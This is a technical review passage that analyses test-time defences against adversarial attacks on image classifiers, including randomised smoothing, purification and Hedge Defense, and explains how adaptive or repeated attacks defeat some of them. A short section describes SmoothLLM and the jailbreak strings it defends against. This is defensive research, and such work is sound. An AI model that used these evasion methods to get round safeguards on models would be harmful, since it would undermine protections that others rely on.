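A recent method replaces random noise with small shifts of the whole image. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, take the idea from signal processing, where averaging over deliberately disturbed copies of a signal can recover detail that a coarse measurement has lost. Their procedure has four steps:

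1. Shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d, horizontally and vertically. This gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 when d is 3.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Shift the resulting features back, so that they line up with the original image.
4. Average the features and pass the result through the rest of the network.

The attacker computed the change for the image in its original position, and the network responds to that change differently when the image moves. If these responses were uncorrelated across N copies, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √N, which is 7 for 49 copies. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.09 to 0.41 in the layers of one vision transformer. For responses of equal size with correlation ρ, the average keeps a fraction √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ) of the original size. With 49 copies, this is 33% at the lowest measured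 correlation and 65% at the highest, so the attack loses much of its effect, but less than the 86% it would lose if the responses were uncorrelated.

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 network with PGD adversarial training. The defence-aware attacker computes gradients through all the shifted copies.

| Attack, radius 8/255 | Static model | Shifted copies, attacker unaware | Shifted copies, attacker aware |
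|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02% | 84.93% | 84.93% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.22% | 56.08% | 53.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Worst case over gradient attacks | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

Unlike small noise, the method recovers a substantial share of the images on which PGD had fooled the network. About 5 of the 8 points gained remain in the worst case when the attacker knows about the defence. Averaging features also does better than an earlier method that averages the network's final outputs over altered copies of the image, which reached 50.60% in the worst case with an unaware attacker.

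The missing AutoAttack figure matters because AutoAttack lowered the defended model's accuracy by almost 4 points more than the other attacks did, even without knowledge of the defence. One of the baselines is also hard to explain. Lao and colleagues report that their method raises the AutoAttack accuracy of a TRADES model from 46.81% to 54.02%. The TRADES model on RobustBench has the same architecture family and clean accuracy (84.92%), but scores 53.08% under AutoAttack without a test-time defence. If the two are the same model, the gain is about 1 point rather than 7.

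Plain noise sometimes does better than shifting. In stereo matching, where a network estimates distance from two camera images, a PGD attack with a radius of 0.005 raised the average error to 63.97. Shifted copies reduced it to 17.98, but randomised smoothing, Lao and colleagues' plain-noise baseline, reduced it to 11.06. Shifted copies did better against a stronger PGD attack with a radius of 0.02.

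Using 49 copies raises the defender's time per image only from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds on a ResNet-50, because the copies can run in parallel. An attacker who accounts for the defence needs 10.6 GB of memory for one ImageNet-sized image, up from 346 MB. Lao and colleagues argue that this protects the model by making such attacks impractical on standard hardware. This protection is weak, because many graphics cards have more than 10.6 GB of memory and an attacker can rent one.

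### What a vote can guarantee

All the results so far depend on the attacks the researchers chose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the underlying network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image.

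Suppose the network gives the top class with probability p, where p is above one half. An attacker who moves the image by an L2 distance s shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The guarantee has to allow for the least favourable arrangement of the class regions, in which this shift removes as much probability from the top class as possible. In that arrangement the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the probability of the top class falls to

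Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

This stays above one half as long as s is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can reach an L2 length of 1.74, more than five times R. The certificate therefore does not cover most of the changes that such an attacker may make. These changes may still fail to alter the answer, but the proof does not guarantee that they will.

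The defender has to estimate p by classifying noisy copies. To keep the chance of a false guarantee small, the calculation uses a lower confidence bound on p, so the defender must classify many copies. Even if all n copies receive the same class, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the largest radius that can be certified when all n copies agree, for noise with σ = 0.25 and for Gaussian noise as weak as the uniform noise of Wu and colleagues.

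| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Random Self-Ensemble achieves good average accuracy with ten votes, but ten votes certify practically nothing. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image. Adding votes brings diminishing returns, and certifying a radius of 1.74 at σ = 0.25 would take about four trillion unanimous votes. Raising σ is more effective because the radius grows in proportion to it, but stronger noise makes the network less accurate and so lowers p. Because the radius depends on σ, the small noise discussed earlier cannot give a useful certificate. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.07, while L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed 0.5.

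Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on Gaussian noise so they would stay accurate at these strengths. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images against L2 changes of up to 0.5. An ImageNet input usually has about 150,000 values, so an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly would move each value by only a third of a brightness step.

### The game of Pal and Vidal

A certificate describes what one defence can withstand, but not whether a different defence would do better. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pairing of an attack and a defence where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

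Their game has two classes and a classifier f, whose sign gives the predicted class. For each image x, the attacker chooses a change a(x) and the defender chooses a shift v, each with an L2 length of at most ε. Both move at once, and the classifier receives x + a(x) + v. The attacker wins if the predicted class is no longer that of x. Three assumptions keep the mathematics simple:

- The classifier is locally linear, meaning that the boundary is flat within a distance of 2ε of each image.
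- The attacker sees the image, but the defender must use the same shift for all images or draw a shift at random without looking at the image.
- Each side knows the other's strategy, including any probabilities, but not the outcome of a random draw.

The best attack follows from the flat boundary. The shortest way across it has the same direction from every starting point, so the attacker should move the full distance ε straight towards it, whatever the defender does. This is the fast gradient method, a single gradient step of length ε. Let D be the distance of an image from the boundary and u the unit vector that points directly away from the boundary. The classifier then gives the right answer exactly when

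D + u · v ≥ ε.

A shift v is therefore safe for only some images. The best defence is any shift that is safe for the largest share of images, and the defender's accuracy equals that share.

Pal and Vidal call the equilibrium defence "randomized smoothing", but not in the usual sense. The defender draws uniformly from only the set of best shifts, not from all shifts of length up to ε. They also point out that one fixed shift from this set does equally well, so the defender gains nothing from randomness in this game.

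A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let ε = 1, with half the images at +0.8, half at −0.8 and the boundary at 0. Without a shift, the attacker can move every image across the boundary. A shift of between 0.2 and 1 in either direction protects all the images on that side and none on the other, so the best possible accuracy is 50%. Noise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 gives an accuracy of only 40%, because a fifth of the time it falls between −0.2 and 0.2 and protects no images.

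The theorem does not support the claim that uniform noise is the best choice for a defender who cannot react to the input, although Wu and colleagues cite it as proof. The accompanying experiment, which they describe as a test of uniform noise, used one fixed shift that Pal and Vidal computed from the training images.

That experiment used pairs of classes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from a similar dataset of clothing. On a linearised version of the network, averaged over all pairs of digits, the shift raised accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% against the fast gradient method and from 71.9% to 94.0% against PGD. The fast gradient method is the stronger attack here, as the theorem predicts. On the real network, PGD was stronger in the one pair with reported figures (0 and 1). The shift raised accuracy on that pair from 63.0% to 95.6% against the fast gradient method and from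 47.7% to 75.1% against PGD. Both attacks were computed without the shift. This makes no difference if the boundary is flat, but on a real network an attacker who knows a fixed shift can include it in the gradient calculation.

Pal and Vidal assume that the defender's move cannot depend on the input, because the defender knows neither the original image nor its label. This assumption fails in practice, since a defender at test time receives the attacked image and can compute a change from it. The theorem does not cover such a defender, so it does not show that noise is the best response once the defender has seen the attacked image. An attacker who can predict the defender's response may also do better than a single gradient step. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which extends the analysis to a broader class of attacks and defences, likewise describes the equilibrium as holding under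 a "restricted additive-noise model".

### Attackers who adapt or try again

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that most defences that randomly alter the input have too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks such as PGD, when applied properly. They also identified a trade-off. A random change protects the model only if the model responds differently to different draws, but such a model makes mistakes on ordinary images. Training the model on the random changes restores its accuracy by making it respond the same way to every draw, but an attack that works on one draw is then likely to work on the others.

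This trade-off shows in the low accuracy of a conventionally trained network under strong noise and in the failure of small noise against PGD. Wu and colleagues report that AutoAttack did no better against random noise with EoT than without it, and take this as evidence that the noise does not merely hide the gradient. A simpler explanation is that noise raises the TRADES model's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.4 points, so an attacker has little to gain from averaging the gradients.

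Randomness creates a further problem when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose an adversarial example fools the defended model with a probability of 10% on each try, with fresh noise each time. A test that submits it once will usually count it as a success for the defence. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 tries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

Lucas and colleagues (2023) argue on these grounds in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences should avoid randomness where possible. A deterministic model gives the same answer every time an attacker submits the same image. It is also easier to test, because one submission settles whether an adversarial example works. Noise restores the right answer about half the time for FAB on the TRADES model, so five submissions would give a 97% chance of at least one error if the draws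 were independent. Fixing the noise for each image would not solve the problem, because an attacker could change one pixel value slightly and get a new draw. Voting over many noisy copies reduces the problem because the answer then hardly varies between submissions, but with a flat boundary voting also removes the benefit of the noise.

Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a more robust randomised one. Their construction chooses at random between trained classifiers and does not add noise to the input. To see why this can help, suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly, and an attacker can fool either one but no single change fools both. The attacker can always fool a defender who uses only one of them, but a defender who tosses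 a coin to choose between them will be right at least half the time, whichever change the attacker makes.

The two positions are compatible because they rest on different measures. Pinot and colleagues calculate expected accuracy on a single submission, which the coin toss raises from 0% to 50%. If the attacker may try five times, the same defence withstands all five attempts only 3% of the time. Randomness is therefore more useful where each attempt is costly or likely to be noticed, for example in a system that blocks users after a few suspicious requests.

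### Noise followed by a learned denoiser

Strong noise can mask the attacker's change, but it also hides the content of the image. Some defenders therefore add noise and then remove it with a second network, a denoiser trained on ordinary images. The denoiser is meant to restore the content but not the attacker's change, so that a classifier with no special training can process the result.

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) proposed such a method in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. Their second network estimates the score, the direction of change that makes a noisy image more probable as an ordinary image. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input, moves the image in this direction over several steps and averages the classifier's output over several runs. They reported a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues measured 33.7% with stronger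 defence-aware attacks.

The lower figure is still a real gain, because the underlying classifier was conventionally trained and has almost no robust accuracy of its own. But it is well below the 53% that the TRADES model reaches without any defence at test time, and the denoiser adds many network evaluations for each image. The long chain of noisy steps also makes the defence difficult to test. An attacker has to compute gradients through every step and average over the randomness, and a shortcut in either weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

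Diffusion purification follows the same plan with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. The defender adds enough noise to reach an intermediate stage of this process, then runs the model through the remaining steps. In early tests, the defence's robust accuracy rivalled that of adversarial training, but it was considerably lower in later tests.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, traced much of the apparent robustness to two faults in earlier tests. The attacks had used gradients that contained errors. Evaluators had also purified each adversarial example only once, although a real attacker could resubmit it and receive a different random result. Lucas and colleagues raised this second objection against random defences in general. With both faults corrected, the defence largely failed. A majority vote over several purified copies restored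 some robustness, but an attack designed to make broader changes to the image defeated the vote too.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model produce content it has been trained to refuse. The defender makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. The method targets attacks that append a computed string of characters to a request, since these strings often stop working when a few characters change. Its guarantee assumes that, for some number k, the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string have changed. If each copy has an 80% chance of at least k such changes, for example, a majority of 11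 copies will resist the attack 98.8% of the time. But the assumption need not hold for a jailbreak written in ordinary language, which can keep its meaning despite a few misspelt words, and later work has challenged the defence with attacks that depend less on exact characters.

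## Crafting a counter-perturbation by attacking every class at once

Random noise doesn't use the model's gradients, which the defender can compute as easily as a white-box attacker can. Gradient steps can move an image much further in one chosen direction than noise of the same size. Choosing the direction is difficult, however, because the defender doesn't know the true label or whether anyone has attacked the image.

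### Attacking the predicted class

The simplest method is to treat the model's prediction as the label and run PGD against it. If the image is an adversarial example, the prediction is wrong, and pushing the model away from it may restore the correct one. Let p_c be the model's probability for class c, and let w be the predicted class. The derivative of the loss −log p_w is p_w − 1 with respect to the logit of w, and p_c with respect to the logit of any other class c. A step that raises this loss therefore pushes the predicted class's logit down and all the others up, most strongly that of the runner-up, which may well be the true class.

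In the experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues attacked the TRADES model's answers to PGD examples in this way. The second attack corrected 66% of the wrong answers but changed 46% of the right ones to wrong ones, a net loss of 623 correct answers. The first attack had fooled the model on 34% of the images, and at these rates the method would break even only if that figure were about 41%.

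The method does even more harm to unattacked images. If the model classifies such an image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so attacking that prediction is the same calculation as an ordinary PGD attack. The TRADES model would misclassify roughly the 2,908 images on which PGD had succeeded, and its clean accuracy would fall from 84.92% to about 56%, apart from any natural errors that the change happened to correct. A usable objective has to leave correct predictions unchanged, even though the defender cannot tell which predictions are correct.

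### Hedge Defense step by step

Hedge Defense raises the loss for every class at once. The name refers to hedge funds, which hold opposing investments to limit the risk from any one of them. Given a received image x′, the defender looks for

x_hed = argmax Σ_c L(f(x″), c), over all x″ with ‖x″ − x′‖ ≤ ε_d,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and the sum runs over all C classes. On CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

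1. Add uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to each value of the received image.
2. Run the model, add up the cross-entropy losses for all ten classes and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by 4/255 in the direction in which the sum rises.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from its value in the received image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 gradient steps, then classify the result.

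These are the settings of the PGD attack, except that the loss is different. Step 1 alone is the noise defence of the previous sections, so comparing Hedge Defense with noise isolates the effect of the gradient steps. The 20 steps add up to 80/255, ten times the defence radius, which is more than enough for every value to reach its limit. The changed images still look like the originals. Wu and colleagues found that their structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images, was generally above 0.90.

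One forward pass gives the losses for all the classes, so the number of classes hardly affects the amount of computation. Each image takes 21 forward passes and 20 backward passes for the gradients. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 46 times that of the static model. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable because the defender needs no more computation than the attacker. However, the defender has to process every image that arrives, while an attacker processes only the images they attack.

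The method needs no retraining or second network, so a defender can add it to an existing classifier. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), for example, applies it to CLIP as a baseline, with 20 steps and a smaller defence radius of 4/255.

### What the summed loss measures

The objective can also be written as a distance from complete indecision. Let u be the uniform output, which gives every class the probability 1/C. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

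KL(u, f) = Σ_c (1/C) · log[(1/C) / p_c]

is zero when the model's output is uniform and grows as the output moves away from it. Multiplying by C and rearranging gives

Σ_c −log p_c = C · KL(u, f) + C log C.

The last term is a constant, so increasing the summed loss is the same as moving the output away from uniform. (The paper prints the constant as log C, but this doesn't affect the maximisation.) Wu and colleagues also tried maximising the divergence directly and got the same performance, as the identity implies.

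They use this identity to suggest why the method works. They argue that attacks usually produce low-confidence outputs, so moving the output away from uniform may return an adversarial example to the sharper output typical of natural images. An unattacked image already has a sharp output, so a step in the same direction should do it little harm.

With more than two classes, however, an output can be far from uniform and still give its two most likely classes about the same probability. The table shows the summed loss for four possible outputs over ten classes.

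| Output | Summed loss |
|---|---|
| Every class at 10% | 23.0 |
| Two classes at 49.5% each, the other eight sharing 1% | 54.9 |
| One class at 99%, the other nine sharing 1% | 61.2 |
| Two classes at 49.95% each, the other eight sharing 0.1% | 73.3 |

The output in the last row is an exact tie between the two leading classes, yet its summed loss is higher than that of the confident answer above it. Most of the sum comes from classes with almost no probability. Making these classes even less likely can raise the sum more than making one of the two leading classes the clear winner does.

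Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse on unattacked images, taking steps that lower the summed loss. This works as an attack that does not need the true label. It lowered the conventionally trained model's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06% and the TRADES model's from 84.92% to 79.97%. They take this as a sign that the opposite direction adds robustness. The experiment supports that direction for images that start on the correct side of the decision boundary. But an adversarial example starts on the wrong side, and to return it has to cross a point where the wrong class and the true class are tied. Moving away from undecided outputs does not obviously bring it closer to that point.

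### When the true class can overtake

The gradient of the summed loss shows how each step acts on the logits. For one class c, the loss is −z_c + log Σ exp(z_i). Adding this up over all the classes and differentiating gives

∇ Σ_c L(f(x), c) = C · Σ_c (p_c − 1/C) · ∇z_c.

Each logit has a weight of C · (p_c − 1/C), and the weights add up to zero. A step pushes a logit up if its class has a probability above 1/C and down if the probability is below 1/C. This threshold is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

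Suppose there are three classes and an attacked image has these probabilities:

| Class | Probability | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, now predicted | 0.51 | +0.53 |
| True class | 0.42 | +0.26 |
| Third class | 0.07 | −0.79 |

The step raises both leading logits and lowers the third. It raises the wrong class's logit about twice as much as the true class's. If each logit moved by half its weight, the probabilities would become 0.56, 0.40 and 0.04. The summed loss would rise, but so would the probability of the wrong class.

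The same holds for any number of classes. The predicted class has a probability of at least 1/C, so its weight is never negative, and the summed loss never pushes its logit down directly. Wu and colleagues instead expect the wrong classes to dominate the gradient, because their outputs are steeper, and expect the step to lower those classes' logits. This can be true of wrong classes with probabilities below 1/C, but not of a wrong class the model currently predicts. If that class has a steep logit, the gradient will mostly push it further up.

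For the true class to overtake, its logit must gain at least log(0.51/0.42), or 0.19, on the wrong one. The weights alone work against this, so the gain has to come from the way the logits respond to changes in the image. Write g_w, g_t and g_o for the gradients of the logits of the wrong, true and third classes. For a small step along the gradient (leaving out the sign function), the true class gains on the wrong one if

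0.26 · (|g_t|² − g_t·g_w) + 0.79 · (g_w·g_o − g_t·g_o) > 0.53 · (|g_w|² − g_t·g_w).

If the three gradients are at right angles, the products of different gradients are all zero. The true logit must then be at least 1.43 times as steep as the wrong one, which is the opposite of the condition that Wu and colleagues propose. They measured images that Hedge Defense had corrected and found that the wrong class was generally steeper, so this simple case cannot describe those images.

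The term for the third class can also help correct the prediction, because lowering the third logit can lower the wrong one if both depend on the same features of the image. Suppose an attack makes the model classify a ship as a dog, and deer is the next most likely animal. A change that makes the picture look less like a deer may also make it look less like a dog, while leaving the evidence for a ship intact. CIFAR-10 has eight other classes that could have this effect. If they share the remaining 7% equally, the weights are 4.1 for the wrong class, 3.2 for the true class and about −0.9 for each of the eight. The two leading classes are then pushed up almost equally hard, and the outcome depends more on the others. Wu and colleagues did not measure how the gradients of different logits are related, so it is unknown how often this happens.

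### The linear explanation

Wu and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a model that has two classes, +1 and −1, and takes a single number x as input. The true class is +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The model gives each class a score and predicts the class with the higher score. The score of the true class changes slowly with x (slope k_t), while the score of the wrong class changes quickly (slope k_f).

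The learned model underestimates the score of class +1 by a small amount, ζ(k_t + k_f), which moves the decision boundary from 0 to ζ. The attacker and the defender may each change x by at most ε.

Take k_t = 1, k_f = 5, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.5. For positive x, the learned scores are x − 3 for class +1 and −5x for class −1. An input at x = 1.2 belongs to class +1, and the model classifies it correctly. The attacker lowers the score of the true class by moving x down by 1, to 0.2. This is below the learned boundary at 0.5, so the model now predicts class −1.

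In the paper's account, the defender then lowers the sum of the two scores. For positive x this sum is −4x − 3, which falls as x grows because the wrong class's steep score outweighs the true class's gentle one. The defender therefore raises x by 1, back to 1.2, and the answer is correct again. If the true class had the steeper score, the same rule would move x further in the attacker's direction.

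Lowering the raw scores is different from raising the summed cross-entropy, although the paper treats the two as equivalent. Cross-entropy depends on probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the difference between the scores. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, applies the actual objective to the same example.

Let m be the margin, the score of the true class minus that of the wrong class, and let p be the probability of the true class. With two classes, the summed loss is −log p − log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the margin is

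−(1 − p) + p = 2p − 1.

This slope is negative whenever p is below one half, that is, when the answer is wrong. Raising the summed loss then lowers the margin and strengthens the wrong answer. In the example, the margin is 6x − 3. At x = 0.2, the margin is −1.8, p is 0.14 and the slope is −0.72, so the defender moves x down to −0.8.

| Stage | x | Score of +1 (true) | Score of −1 (wrong) | Answer |
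|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.2 | −1.8 | −6.0 | Right |
| After the attack | 0.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 | Wrong |
| After lowering the sum of the raw scores | 1.2 | −1.8 | −6.0 | Right |
| After raising the summed cross-entropy | −0.8 | −7.0 | 0.8 | Wrong |

The probability of the wrong answer rises from 86% to 99.96%. The two slopes affect the margin only through their sum, k_t + k_f = 6, so with two classes and a softmax, it makes no difference which class is steeper.

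The random start adds noise of up to 1 in either direction, which places x anywhere between −0.8 and 1.2. The learned boundary is at 0.5, so 35% of that range lies above it. If x starts above 0.5, the gradient steps move it up to 1.2 and the model's answer is right; otherwise they move it down to −0.8 and the answer is wrong. Hedge Defense therefore succeeds exactly as often as noise alone in this example. The gradient steps only make the model more confident in the answer the noise has already produced.

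This calculation does not show how the method behaves on real images. With more than two classes, the other classes can affect which of the two leading ones scores higher. The steps are also large. A single step of 4/255 in all 3,072 values has an L2 length of 0.87, while an adversarial example only 0.05 past a flat boundary already withstands nearly all small noise. The first gradient may be a poor guide to the point where such a long step ends, and the image can cross the boundary in a direction that the local slope would not predict. The calculation does show that the linear model cannot explain the gains, because that model's success depends on replacing the cross-entropy with raw scores.

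Wu and colleagues also note that there are inputs no defence of this kind can correct. In the linear model with ε = 1, an input received at x = 0.5 could be an unattacked example of class +1 or an example of class −1 that an attacker has moved up from −0.5. The defender receives the same input in both cases, so it has to treat them identically and will be wrong about one of them. Wu and colleagues exclude such inputs from their main analysis by assuming that no natural example lies within ε of the true boundary.

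### Results against attackers unaware of the defence

Hedge Defense gives consistent gains against attacks on the static model, whatever the explanation. The table shows the results for the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the main comparison, a large network trained with extra data. The last column is the gain divided by the share of images that the attack had fooled, the same calculation as for noise.

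| Attack, radius 8/255 | Static model | Random noise | Hedge Defense | Net share of fooled images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.10% | 90.82% | 90.62% | n/a |
| FAB | 66.70% | 78.82% | 82.28% | 64% |
| Square | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% | 60% |
| RayS | 72.03% | 79.23% | 82.03% | 52% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 67.48% | 71.35% | 78.42% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 71.23% | 75.65% | 79.64% | 42% |
| APGD, aimed at particular wrong classes | 66.17% | 67.45% | 73.00% | 27% |
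| AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% | 26% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 68.24% | 69.46% | 73.86% | 25% |
| PGD | 69.16% | 69.34% | 71.43% | 10% |
| Worst case over all nine | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% | 10% |

Hedge Defense does better than noise against every attack, by margins ranging from 2.1 points for PGD to 7.1 for Carlini-Wagner. It also improves the worst case, which noise barely changes. But this worst-case gain of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 6.5-point gain against AutoAttack that the paper's abstract reports.

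PGD is one of the weaker attacks on the static model, but it becomes the strongest of the nine once the defence is in place. The same happens on the TRADES model. Carlini-Wagner is stronger than PGD without the defence, but with the defence, accuracy is 69.98% under Carlini-Wagner and 58.99% under PGD. This fits the trade-off between strength and stability that Wu and colleagues suggest for Carlini-Wagner.

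For AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues suspect a simpler cause. When AutoAttack fails on an image, the standard implementation returns the original. PGD returns its last attempt, which probably lies close to the decision boundary, and Hedge Defense can push such an image to the wrong side. AutoAttack therefore never tests the images that the defence is most likely to make the model misclassify, so a fair test has to include the failed attempts too.

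The worst-case accuracy rose on all 25 robust models, by 0.9 to 5.4 percentage points, with an average gain of 3.0. Clean accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +0.8 points, with an average loss of about 0.75. Wu and colleagues mention one model whose clean accuracy rose, but their full results show seven. If losing a correct answer on a clean image counts as much as regaining one on an attacked image, these averages mean that the defence improves overall accuracy only when attackers have altered more than a fifth of the incoming images. Most systems would receive far fewer attacked images, so the defence would need a gate or a smaller loss on clean images.

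The pattern is similar in other settings. On CIFAR-100, Hedge Defense raised the strongest model's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.29% to 45.00%, and its worst-case accuracy from 37.26% to 39.78%. Against L2 attacks with a radius of 0.5 on three CIFAR-10 models, it raised worst-case accuracy by 2.3 to 5.0 points, but that comparison used only AutoAttack and its four component attacks, leaving out PGD, which limits the gain elsewhere. Noise was slightly better than Hedge Defense against FAB on two of the three models.

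Croce and colleagues reproduced these gains. They reimplemented the defence from the paper's description and tested it on 1,000 images with APGD examples computed on the static model. On three models, robust accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.9%, from 59.2% to 65.5% and from 45.0% to 54.1%. Wu and colleagues had reported a very similar rise in worst-case accuracy for the first model, from 63.22% to 65.70%. The two groups therefore disagree about attackers who know about the defence, against whom Croce and colleagues found no clear improvement.

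### ImageNet and the conventionally trained model

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues tested two networks trained with a fast form of adversarial training that is practical on such a large dataset. They attacked the networks only with PGD, using up to 10 restarts per image. The table gives the results for 100 attack steps.

| Network | Attack radius | Static model | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 43.38% | 45.43% |
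| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 30.13% | 34.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 2/255 | 44.60% | 47.08% |
| ResNet-101 | 4/255 | 33.18% | 38.54% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper models gain more, but two networks are too few to establish a trend. At a radius of 4/255, increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 lowers the accuracy of the static ResNet-50 from 30.81% to 30.13%, but raises that of the defended one from 34.42% to 34.71%. The extra steps improve the attack on the static model, which the defender is not using. The differences are small, but they show why a longer attack on the static model is no substitute for an attack on the defended one.

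There is no comparable ImageNet result for a conventionally trained network. On CIFAR-10, the gradient steps give the conventional model no gain over random noise. Hedge Defense and noise score 84.29% and 84.37% against FAB, 56.37% and 56.41% against Square, and 15.66% and 15.97% against Carlini-Wagner. Both score zero against PGD. The two differ by at most about 0.3 points, which is similar to the variation between repeated runs.

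This result fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, but the two-class calculation also predicts it, with the random start deciding the answer and the gradient steps reinforcing it. The steps clearly do more on adversarially trained models. On the TRADES model, they raise accuracy over noise alone by 11 points against Carlini-Wagner and 3 points against PGD. Adversarial training must therefore change the model so that the steps can move some images back across the boundary. A steadier output for the true class may be part of this change, but neither the linear model nor the steepness measurement shows how it would produce the effect through a softmax.

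The summed loss may have a higher peak on the true class's side of the boundary. The defender can reach the region around the original image, where an adversarially trained model may be much more confident than at the adversarial example. Long steps from a random start could find that peak even when the slope at the adversarial example points the other way. This would fit the suggestion that the defence returns images to a region where the model's outputs are sharper, as they are for natural examples. Testing this explanation would require comparing the highest summed loss within the defender's reach on each side of the boundary, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

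### The number of steps, the radii and a random choice of class

Wu and colleagues varied Hedge Defense's settings on the TRADES model, mainly against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gain levelled off after a few gradient steps, so a defender could use far fewer than 20 and save most of the computation. The choice of attack matters because Hedge Defense recovers about half of the images on which Carlini-Wagner fools this model, but only 11% of those on which PGD does.

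With the attack radius fixed at 8/255, the method gave clear gains at every defence radius between 4/255 and 32/255. At 4/255 the defender cannot always reach the original image, so the method does not depend on undoing the attack exactly. At 32/255 the defended image may differ from the original by up to 40/255. Wu and colleagues caution that the defence radius cannot grow without limit, because adversarial training protects the true class only near the natural images.

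They then fixed the defence radius at 8/255 and increased the attack radius up to the same value. The number of answers the defence spoiled hardly changed, while the number it corrected grew steadily. They infer that the defence performs better when attacks get stronger. Part of the growth in corrections is automatic, since a larger attack radius fools more images, leaving more for the defence to correct. The attacks were also stronger only against the static model.

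A variant of the method picks one class at random at each step and raises the loss for that class alone. Its average gradient is 1/C times that of the summed loss and so points in the same direction, but the two procedures differ because each step uses only the gradient's sign. Wu and colleagues say the variant brings similar gains on adversarially trained models, but they give no table of results.

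On the conventionally trained model, the variant scored about 1/C against PGD, or 10% on CIFAR-10, which is the accuracy of random guessing. Both noise and the standard version score zero there. A single step is probably enough to drive a conventional model away from its current answer whenever the draw picks the predicted class, and the chance that 20 draws all miss a given class is only 12%. The final answer therefore probably depends more on the draws than on the image. If this is the explanation, the variant would also ruin the model's clean accuracy, which Wu and colleagues do not report.

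## Other objectives for the counter-perturbation

Hedge Defense raises the loss summed over all classes because the defender doesn't know which is the true one. Other defenders have kept the gradient steps but replaced the summed loss with another quantity that doesn't require the label. Some use the model's confidence in its own answer, others a task that needs no labels, and others a second network trained to recognise attacked images. Croce and colleagues re-tested methods of each kind on CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255, using attacks adapted to each defence. Little or none of the claimed gains remained, for reasons that differ between methods.

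### Raising confidence in the current prediction

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, change the image so that the model becomes more confident in whatever class it already predicts. If ŷ(x) is the predicted class for the received image x, the defender looks for

γ = argmin L(f(x + γ), ŷ(x))

and classifies x + γ. The defender starts from γ = 0 and takes K steps of the form

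γ_new = γ_old − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ_old), ŷ(x))).

The standard settings are K = 2 steps of size α = 0.15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Without projection, the two steps can move a pixel value by up to 0.30, more than nine times the usual attack radius. The method needs no training, extra network or extra data, but Croce and colleagues measured an inference time eight times that of the static model.

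An attacker lowers the model's confidence in the true class. Until the attack succeeds, the model still predicts that class, and a step that raises this confidence moves the image away from the decision boundary.

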